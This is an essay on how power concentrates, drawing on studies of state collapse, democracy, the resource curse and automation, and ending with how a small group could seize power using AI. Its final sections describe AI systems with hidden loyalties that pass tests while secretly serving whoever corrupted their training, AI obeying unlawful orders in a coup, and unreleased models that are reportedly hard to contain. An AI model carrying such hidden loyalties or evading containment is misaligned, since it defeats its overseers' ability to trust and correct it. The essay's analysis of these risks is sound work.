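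Large size doesn't seem to prevent collapse from within. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, as the population grew and there were too few elite positions to go round. Neighbours annexed the other states. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but every one eventually collapsed from within. The simulation assumes that this internal pressure acts on all farming states, so its results follow from that assumption and don't confirm it. AI might weaken the pressure, since a ruler with capable machines may need fewer officials.

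### Kemp's case against concentrated power

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that concentrated power destroys societies. Kemp calls a hierarchy that rules through violence a "Goliath". Wismayer explains in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp thinks such hierarchies arise where rulers can easily see, seize and store wealth, such as grain, where a few people can monopolise the best weapons, and where others have nowhere to flee. Elites then compete for status, he argues, by extracting more from everyone else. This weakens society until it can't cope with a rebellion or a drought, partly because its leaders care more about keeping their positions than about solving the problem.

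Kemp supports the argument with data on more than 300 states and with many individual cases. One is Çatalhöyük, a town founded in what is now Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For roughly a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the town was empty. Kemp sees rising inequality before almost every decline.

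*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models mathematically one way this could work. Factions in a state choose between accepting the status quo and a costly rebellion. A little discontent usually does no harm, but it can suddenly bring down the state once enough political inequality has built up. The model state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data to test the model, so they checked how much its results changed with its assumptions.

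The Irish Times (2025) called *Goliath's Curse* a "powerful if uneven" portrait of collapse. A serious difficulty is that researchers can learn little about how often inequality leads to collapse by looking only at places that collapsed. If most successful cities also became unequal, rising inequality would precede nearly every collapse even if it had caused none of them. Researchers also have to count the unequal places that survived.

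The database also leaves out Venice and the Zapotec, whose capital was Monte Albán, so a comparison based on it would miss two of the best-known examples of long-lasting shared power. There were good reasons for these omissions. Kemp excluded city-states on principle and dropped 30 other entries because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain.

Kemp also claims that ordinary people often do better after a collapse. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people in its territory were about eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and they grew taller again after it fell. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended, but it rose in central Mexico after the fall of the city of Teotihuacan. Another of Kemp's examples is Somalia, where mortality and extreme poverty fell in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. That government had been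 exceptionally bad, however, and a famine killed some 200,000 people in 1992. The severe collapses that Blanton and colleagues describe are another reason to doubt Kemp's claim, at least where the fallen government had provided food and security.

### Do unequal places fall sooner?

Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, come closest to directly testing Kemp's claim about inequality. They used settlements from the last 10,000 years in Asia, Europe and the Americas, with more than 800 cases in their main statistical model. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of house sizes, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 if a few houses take up nearly all the space. They measured persistence by how long people lived continuously in each settlement.

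More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer. After Lawrence and colleagues adjusted for population, rank among neighbouring settlements, region and time since farming began, the slope was 0.07 with a P value of 0.06. A result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if there were no real relationship, just missing the usual 5% threshold. They also checked how long each settlement survived after the period its houses date from. This had almost no relationship with inequality, so unequal settlements were not noticeably closer to abandonment. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Kemp's argument, although a village can survive the fall of the state that ruled it.

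The study suggests that inequality and persistence both rise with a settlement's scale, and does not conclude that inequality helps settlements last. A large town has more kinds of work, which makes it more adaptable and spreads incomes further apart. It can also draw food from smaller settlements in a bad year, but the study could not determine whether those settlements ended sooner as a result. A large city that survives at its neighbours' expense would look resilient in this dataset even if the region as a whole was not.

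Dating is another problem. Average persistence ranged from 14 years in western Europe, where tree rings can date a house almost to the year, to 2,177 years on the American Great Plains, where researchers had to date hut circles by stone tools whose style hardly changed. Gaps in occupation are easy to miss on the Plains. To account for these differences, Lawrence and colleagues compared each site with its own regional average, which helps but can't reveal gaps that were missed. They also usually had house sizes from only one period of a settlement's life.

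The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about control, because it measures wealth. *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025), which covers 1,176 sites and more than 47,000 houses, finds that the form of government explains only part of the variation in house sizes. Athens and Mohenjo-daro had collective governments and houses of relatively equal size. The Aztec capital Tenochtitlan also counted as collectively governed, but its houses were very unequal in size.

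*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how concentrated power was and how far ordinary people could take part in government in 31 societies, some of them at more than one date. In the 20 cases with data on house sizes, inequality in house size accounted for about 52% of the variation in concentration of power but only 5% of the variation in participation. The 52% is probably too high, because one of the paper's signs of concentrated power was a palace more than five times the size of an average house, and such a palace can also raise measured inequality.

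Wealth is probably a poor guide to who controls AI for the same reason. The founders of an AI lab might give away most of their shares but keep the votes that decide what its models do. A country could tax AI companies heavily and divide the money equally while one official chose the models' values.

### Modern democracies

Records for modern countries are better, but they cover a much shorter period. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), the political scientist Adam Przeworski and three colleagues examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They estimated that a democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, could expect to last about eight years. The estimate rose to 33 years for incomes between $2,000 and $4,000, and to a century for incomes between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy in the study fell when income per person was above $6,055, Argentina's level in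 1975.

In a follow-up article, Przeworski and Limongi counted 736 country-years of democratic rule above that income, with no failures. The yearly risk could still be as high as 3/736, or about 0.4%, according to a common rule of thumb for the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a third of rich democracies would fall within a century. The true uncertainty is larger, because most of these countries were allies of the United States during the Cold War and their fates weren't independent. The 2006 military coup in Thailand is often cited as a later exception. Elected leaders can also weaken a democracy without a coup, and Blanton and colleagues list Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela among the countries where democracy has eroded.

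These figures mainly show that wealth protects democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, examines whether democracy also produces wealth. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, so simply comparing income before and after could make recovery look like a benefit of democracy. The paper therefore adjusts for each country's earlier path of income. Using data from 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, it estimates that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. Other economists have found smaller effects or none, and the result depends partly on which countries researchers count as democracies.

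The difference in variance may matter more for resilience. Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so growth is unlikely to have caused the change of leader. Growth shifted markedly after autocrats died, sometimes up and sometimes down, but not after democratic leaders did. A country with few checks on its ruler therefore depends heavily on one person. It may do very well, as admirers of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew point out, but it can't count on the successor being as capable.

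Swings in growth leave an economy smaller in the long run, even if the average growth rate stays the same. An economy that grows by 2% every year is 2.7 times as large after fifty years. One that alternates between growing by 10% and shrinking by 6% has the same average growth rate but is only 2.3 times as large.

Official figures may also overstate how well autocracies perform. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared official growth figures with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

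### Why democracies rarely have famines

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famines usually threaten a small part of the population, often less than 5 or 10%, and a government can prevent most of them quite cheaply, for example by paying people to work on public projects so they can buy food. In a democracy, newspapers report the first deaths, opposition politicians demand action, and a government that wants re-election has a strong reason to respond.

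China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed close to 30 million people by Sen's account. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the central government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. No newspaper could correct the figure, and no opposition party could force a change of policy. India has had no famine on the scale of the Bengal disaster of 1943 since independence in 1947. Sen also compares African countries in the early 1980s. Food production fell by 17% in Botswana and 38% in Zimbabwe, which both held contested elections, but neither had a famine. It fell by only 11 or 12% in Sudan and Ethiopia, where many people starved.

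Critics point to severe hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both had elected governments. Whether these are counterexamples depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy, which makes Sen's rule hard to test. Sen also accepts that elections and a free press work far less well against slow problems such as malnutrition, which gets less news coverage than starvation. With Jean Drèze, he estimated that nearly 4 million fewer people would have died in India each year if it had had China's lower ordinary death rate.

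Sen's cases are more useful for thinking about AI than the averages for ancient states, because they show how an error went uncorrected. In China in 1959, the people who knew that the reported grain didn't exist had reasons to keep quiet, and those who wanted a different policy had no way to get one. A company or government with sole control of advanced AI could have the same problem. Outside researchers who could examine its systems would help expose errors, as newspapers did in India.

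### From states to AI

Evidence about how countries are governed is weaker when applied to who controls a technology. None of these studies measured how many organisations controlled a society's most important technology. Democracies and dictatorships can each depend on one AI company or have several, so evidence that democracies avoid famines doesn't show that ten AI developers are safer than two.

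Past rulers needed taxes, soldiers and labour from their people, which gave them a reason to share power. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues found that governments funded by mines, trade routes or war booty tended to be more autocratic. If AI gives governments a similar source of income, the conditions that made shared power work in Monte Albán or Venice may not hold.

Historical samples also consist of societies that could fail one at a time. When people abandoned Monte Negro, nearby cities carried on, and archaeologists can now compare them. If most of the world comes to depend on the same few AI systems, there may be only one case to observe, and an average lifetime of 160 or 600 years among separate societies would be weak evidence about its chances of surviving.

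## Automation and the leverage of ordinary people

Past rulers needed many people to grow food, pay taxes, fight and keep records, and those people could strike, flee or refuse orders. Some advocates of spreading control over AI worry that automation will take this leverage away. Their argument has four premises: rulers share power largely because they need people's cooperation; AI can replace the people they need; rulers who no longer need the public have less reason to serve it; and formal rights such as the vote may not last without that reason. The conclusion depends on all four, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

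### Why rulers share power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), treat democracy as a bargain between a rich elite and a poorer majority. An elite that fears a revolt can promise to share its wealth, but it has little reason to keep the promise once the crowds have gone home, and the crowds know this. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the majority can then set taxes itself. In the simplest version of the model, a revolt destroys a fraction μ of national income and the majority takes what is left. If the rich currently receive a fraction θ, the majority gets 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ with one. Revolt therefore pays when

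θ > μ

If the rich receive 50% of income and a revolt would destroy 40% of it, they have to make concessions. If automated surveillance and policing raised that loss to 80%, they wouldn't have to. But automation may also increase their share of income, which would give people more to gain from revolting, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from how many supporters a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group within it whose support keeps the leader in office. A ruler with a budget of 100 can pay each member of a 10-person coalition 10, but each member of a 10,000-person coalition only 0.01. Suppose the same 100 would buy clean water worth 0.5 to every person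 in the country. Coalition members would prefer the money if there were fewer than 200 of them and the water if there were more, since 100/200 = 0.5. Equally selfish rulers could therefore have reason to pay a small coalition but provide water to a large one.

In a dictatorship, the coalition consists mainly of the people who run the army, the police and the treasury, so machines that do their work could shrink it directly. In a democracy, its size depends on how many votes it takes to win, and automation doesn't change that number. AI would have to weaken democracy in some other way, such as by making it easier for a leader to ignore election rules.

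Both theories have some historical support. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) recounts how bronze weapons were effective but so scarce that a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantries, and power and wealth became less concentrated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. His argument fits the finding that premodern governments with income from mines or war booty tended to be more autocratic.

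But Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor. Industrial societies gained both at roughly the same time as they came to need educated workers, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. If ideas and wealth mattered most, people would lose less from automation than the argument implies.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without a coup and without any AI system seeking power. People deliberately steer economies, cultures and states, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

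Most demand in the economy comes from consumers, who have money mainly because they work. As AI improves, a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a firm that doesn't. It takes years to train a human expert, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Expectations speed up automation. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has little reason to study it, and employers have little reason to train accountants, so employers have to rely on AI even more. In a mild outcome, people live well on shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

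Beliefs and customs have also depended on people to carry them, so one that badly harmed its community usually died out with that community, which limited the damage. That limit could disappear if AI systems write, recommend and read much of a society's material. An early example of machines helping to spread a pattern of behaviour is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

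States rely on people for taxes, security and law. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would gain less from educating its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but AI systems that replaced them might obey it. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a law. Laws written by AI could become too complicated for citizens or politicians to understand without AI.

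A healthy state might correct an economy that no longer serves people, but economic power can also influence the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape policy and public opinion for decades. Even a successful correction can shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can keep buying what they want, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

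Automation can reduce ordinary people's leverage even without concentrated control over AI. A hundred rival companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one, and probably faster, because each would fear falling behind. Adding more AI developers would therefore do little to preserve ordinary people's leverage unless those people also had a share in the decisions or the income.

The argument relies more on incentives and historical parallels than on measurement. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't show how strong each effect would be, so it is hard to tell whether the process would take ten years or a hundred, or stop halfway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. A war, a financial crash or public opposition could break that pattern.

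### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a related argument about the motives of governments and companies. They think both look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer junior employees and eventually replacing managers. AI companies, and the governments that tax them, would then earn most of their income without the public's help.

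Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists describe in countries rich in oil or minerals. A rentier state lives mainly on income from such a resource instead of taxing its people's work. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. In the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, company taxes of all kinds made up only 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when the budgets of OECD countries start to look like those of oil states.

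Oil income doesn't always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, think that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a serious rebellion. A ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones might have much less to fear from rebels, and so less reason to spend the money on the public.

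Norway is a better counterexample. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, yet it is a stable democracy, and its national investment fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how the state brought the oil under political control by taking a large part in production and taxing it heavily. When Norway found oil, it already had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. If AI income works the same way, a country's chances of staying democratic depend heavily on how good its institutions are before the money arrives.

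Norway is still imperfect evidence about a fully automated economy, because most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and it has always needed its workers. The resource curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

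Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But AI companies need customers, and people without an income can't buy much. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich people could trade mostly with one another, in land, energy, computing power and whatever else they want. That seems possible, but it would be a very large change for the United States, where consumer spending makes up around 70% of output.

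### Who would receive the income

A simple calculation shows how automation could concentrate income even if nobody's shareholdings changed. Suppose the best-paid tenth of the population earns 30% of all labour income, meaning wages and salaries, and 70% of all capital income, such as profits, rent and interest. If L is labour's share of total income, the top tenth receives

0.3L + 0.7(1 − L) = 0.7 − 0.4L

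With L at 55%, the top tenth gets 48% of all income. If L falls to 10%, it gets 66%.

| Labour's share of income | Share of the top tenth | Share of everyone else | Growth needed to keep everyone else's total income level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 48% | 52% | none |
| 40% | 54% | 46% | 13% |
| 25% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 66% | 34% | 53% |

If AI makes the economy much more productive, the other nine-tenths could lose a third of their share and still be richer. People who live on wages alone are less likely to be richer. Total wages fall from 55% of income to 10%, so the economy would have to grow to 5.5 times its size to keep total wages the same.

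These percentages are assumptions and could change. Wide ownership through pension funds would lower the top tenth's 70% share of capital income, while its 30% share of labour income would rise if only a few star performers and executives kept their jobs. The calculation also leaves out taxes. A government could undo the whole shift by moving 18% of national income from the top tenth to everyone else, through means such as cash payments or public funds. Many rich countries already spend around a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, so a transfer of this size is conceivable. It is less clear that people without economic leverage could get a government to make it.

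### Wages and jobs in 2026

American workers' share of income is already at its lowest since the official series began in 1947, at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). It peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as stable at around 60% for a century, but they use a different dataset from the official series, which covers American businesses. Under the assumptions above, the drop from 66.2% to 52.8% would have raised the top tenth's share of income by about five percentage points.

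*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that hourly pay was flat or slightly down after inflation in the second quarter, while profit margins reached a record. AI probably caused little of this. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind these figures came mostly from a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment.

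Employment figures don't show mass replacement either. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined a form on which New York companies must say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May, one company had reported that it did, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies have a reason not to report AI's role, so this may be an undercount. AI may also reduce employment without layoffs, since firms can hire fewer people. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

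Young people looking for their first job may already be feeling this. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment among new graduates had risen 1.6 points to 5.6% by early 2026, and AI may be part of the reason. This would match the first stage of Drago and Laine's forecast. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that jobs exposed to AI also differ from other jobs in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do them remotely, so the early findings are weak signals.

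### Will people still be paid to work?

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, groups experts on AI and jobs by how soon they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and how strongly they expect the economy to create new work. It places the economist Anton Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the alarmed. It places the economist David Autor among the optimists, and the economist Daron Acemoglu among those who expect change to take longer.

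Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect people to keep working. Even if AI could do every job better than people, computing power would be limited, so it would make sense to use it where AI's lead was greatest and leave the other jobs to people. This suggests that people would have work, but it doesn't show that the work would pay well. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that can do a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year. An equally good human couldn't expect to earn much more than that. Pay could even fall below the cost of food and housing.

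Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that people would keep some competitive advantages even after AI could outperform them in all cognitive and physical labour. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer human teachers, but those teachers would go unpaid if parents had no income and the state no longer gained from funding schools. Even if a few million popular human performers, priests and carers kept their jobs, labour's share of income could still fall to 10%.

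Narayanan and Kapoor make a different case, based on the work of software engineers. They divide this work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly automated the writing. In a study of 100,000 developers, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases, which suggests that the rest of the job still depended on people. This is good evidence about why programmers weren't replaced by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about later systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may take over more decisions, but they expect people to move on to harder ones, and they point out that laws can require a human to remain accountable.

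Rising wages wouldn't prove the pessimists wrong, because wages could rise before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model of this, inspired by simulations Korinek ran with a colleague. In the model, wages grow while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Today's wage figures are equally consistent with the early part of that curve and with a future in which work keeps its value.

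### Whether votes are enough

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that democracies would tolerate a permanent underclass. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he points out that few people in either American party believe in an entirely free market on principle, and that voters on both sides share a fear or dislike of AI. Politicians would have to respond if most voters suffered.

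Leverage doesn't seem to come only from being useful to the economy. Most pensioners no longer work, can't strike and wouldn't be much use as soldiers, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that need everyone else's work, and many people support pensions because they expect to draw one. No society has yet had nearly everyone in the pensioners' position.

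The long fall in labour's share is also a reason not to rely too much on the vote. American voters had six decades to reverse it and did not. Living standards rose over that period, so voters may not have tried very hard, and a sudden loss of jobs would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

Barak's argument assumes that democracy survives, but the same essay explains why it might not. A government that wants to harass its opponents currently needs tax officials and police officers, who might leak, resign or refuse, while AI systems might do none of these things. The people who wrote surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI can do with personal data, and courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible failure, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to decide what to propose, draft it and interpret existing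 law. Similarly, in ancient Rome, the Senate kept meeting and consuls kept taking office long after Augustus and his successors had taken the real power.

Votes and economic leverage are not fully independent safeguards, because people who can strike are better able to defend an election that a government tries to cancel. Once people lose that leverage, their votes may still matter a great deal, but they depend more on courts, honest officials and a press that can find out what the government is doing.

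### How much slow adoption helps

Narayanan and Kapoor have long expected AI to spread slowly. *Lab vs. Life*, a response to their earlier work, quotes their forecast that large economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely.

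Other evidence points to faster change. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, whereas electricity took over 30 years to reach farms after it reached cities. Using AI occasionally is very different from reorganising a company around it, so these figures contradict Narayanan and Kapoor less directly than they seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more serious challenge to their view. Sufficiently capable AI could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by learning a company's procedures on the job, which would make the history of electricity a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

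The argument about leverage doesn't depend on rapid automation, because gradual disempowerment could take decades. Slower automation would give people time to change laws and ownership while employers and governments still needed them. It could also make the loss of leverage harder to notice, since no single year would look like an emergency.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose laws that keep people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such rules become more tempting to evade as they become more expensive to follow, and that countries without them may grow faster. Competition is less of a problem within one country, because a liability law applies to every competitor, but competition between countries could make such laws unsustainable unless enough countries adopt similar ones.

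### Giving people capable AI

Wide access to capable models might replace some of the leverage that people lose. Barak wants journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI so they can scrutinize the government, and wants courts and legislatures to have it too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for the person to follow. Drago and Laine would first build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later give each person an AI that answers to that person.

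These proposals would probably do more to help people contest decisions than to help them earn a living. A local reporter with a strong model could check thousands of government contracts for fraud, a job that once needed a team. But an unemployed accountant with the same model as every company has nothing extra to offer them. The owner of a data centre can run a million copies, while the accountant may be able to afford one. To share in the income, the accountant would need a stake in the computing power or in the companies that own it, or a claim on the taxes those companies pay.

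## How a small group could take power with AI

Automation could take away ordinary people's leverage even if nobody planned it. A small group could also take power on purpose, by having AI do work that once required thousands of willing people.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, described how a small group could gain power through slow drift or deliberate seizure. In her example of slow drift, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide what to invest in and shape what everyone else believes. This could happen without anyone ever clearly breaking the law. In a deliberate seizure, by contrast, somebody eventually has to give an order that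 many people would want to refuse.

Safeguards against a coup may not work against a gradual buildup of wealth and influence. A soldier or an AI system that refuses illegal orders can stop a coup, but can do little about a series of lawful mergers and campaign donations. The two routes to power can also reinforce each other, since a very rich group is better placed to seize a government, and controlling a government makes it easy to get rich.

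### Why coups have needed many people

The leader of a military coup needs some soldiers to act and most of the others to stay in their barracks. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argued that officers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters work hard to look as if they have already won. 80,000 Hours points to cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Even these coups depended on the choices of many more people than took part in them.

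Soldiers ordered to help seize power sometimes refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber. The soldiers mostly avoided using force, and 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

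A little arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose a plot needs k people, and each of them has a probability r of refusing or warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

(1 − r)ᵏ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing (r = 5%), a plot that needs 10 people has a 60% chance that none will refuse, and one that needs 100 has a 0.6% chance. Real soldiers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent. One refusal can set off many more, or a whole regiment can go along because nobody wants to be the first to object. A plot can also survive some refusals. Still, a plot that needs fewer people is generally much easier to carry out and keep secret.

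AI could reduce the number of people needed for a coup to a handful. If AI systems flew the drones, ran the communications and guarded the buildings, a coup leader would need only the people who control those systems. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd decide more or less separately whether to obey, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same decision. Every copy of a well-trained model would refuse, but if the model were badly trained or corrupted, there might be no refusals at all.

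The past stability of democracies may be a poor guide to countries whose armies and ministries run largely on AI. According to 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never suffer coups and rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, but that record comes entirely from a world in which coup leaders needed human soldiers and officials.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the risk that an AI seizes power for a small group that controls it. They think this risk is comparable in importance to the more familiar one, in which a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself, but gets much less attention. They identify three things that would make such a coup more likely.

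One is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A government might train its military systems to obey the head of state directly, perhaps because that seems like a natural extension of the chain of command. The danger would appear only when the head of state gave an unlawful order, such as Yoon's order to clear the chamber, and the systems carried it out. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI removes the human limitations that still constrained earlier American presidents as they expanded their powers. A president can personally supervise very few of the officials who act in the president's name, but would have much less need to rely on their judgement if the president's instructions went into every AI system in the government.

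A small group could also take power through AI systems with hidden loyalties. Such a system might behave as intended in every test and in daily work while secretly serving whoever corrupted its training, such as a company's leader, a rogue employee or a foreign state. Honest officials might then install it throughout a government without knowing about its loyalty. Because developers increasingly use AI to help build new models, a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, including ones that an army later adopts.

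The third is exclusive access to strong capabilities. A group with AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design could plan in ways its opponents can't follow. It could also hide loyalties in its models more easily, because outsiders would be examining them with weaker tools. Open loyalty to a president doesn't depend on exclusive access, since ordinary military AI that everyone understands could be enough to take power.

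### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A lead of a few months has not given any of them overwhelming power, but Cotra argues that it could matter far more in an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

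Suppose capability doubles at regular intervals and a rival follows the same path some weeks behind the leader. The leader's capability divided by the rival's is then

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A company that is 13 weeks ahead of its rival is twice as capable if capability doubles every 13 weeks. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, which makes the company about 90 times as capable as its rival.

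| Lead | Doubling every 52 weeks | Every 13 weeks | Every 4 weeks | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 13 weeks | 1.2 times | 2 times | 9.5 times | 90 times |
| 26 weeks | 1.4 times | 4 times | 90 times | 8,200 times |

The pace of AI progress can matter more than how many weeks ahead a company is. If a company's lead over its rival shrank from 26 weeks to 13, but the time AI capability takes to double fell from 13 weeks to two, the company would go from four times as capable as its rival to about 90 times.

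"90 times as capable" is much harder to interpret. If it means doing 90 times as much research, the leader would finish in a week what its rival finishes in 21 months. But to turn that research into power, the leader would still have to build factories and test weapons, and a better model wouldn't speed up physical steps such as concrete setting. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole use of a vast superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threaten the American military. This is the least certain step in her argument, because nobody knows how much of weapons development depends on thinking and how much on physical trial and error.

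The formula also assumes that rapid progress lasts. A 13-week lead produces a factor of 90 only if capability doubles every two weeks for all 13 weeks. If progress reached that speed but stopped after a month, the leader would be only about four times ahead, and its rival would catch up some weeks later.

A company can also lose its lead if its methods are stolen. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026 and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A rival with stolen methods could skip months of research, although it would still need the chips to use them. The same week, Anthropic reported that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. This suggests the feedback loop has started, but a quarter is far from the full automation Cotra has in mind,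 and a company has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as leading.

### Models that stay inside the company

Exclusive access already exists to some degree. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, and some would stop training new ones.

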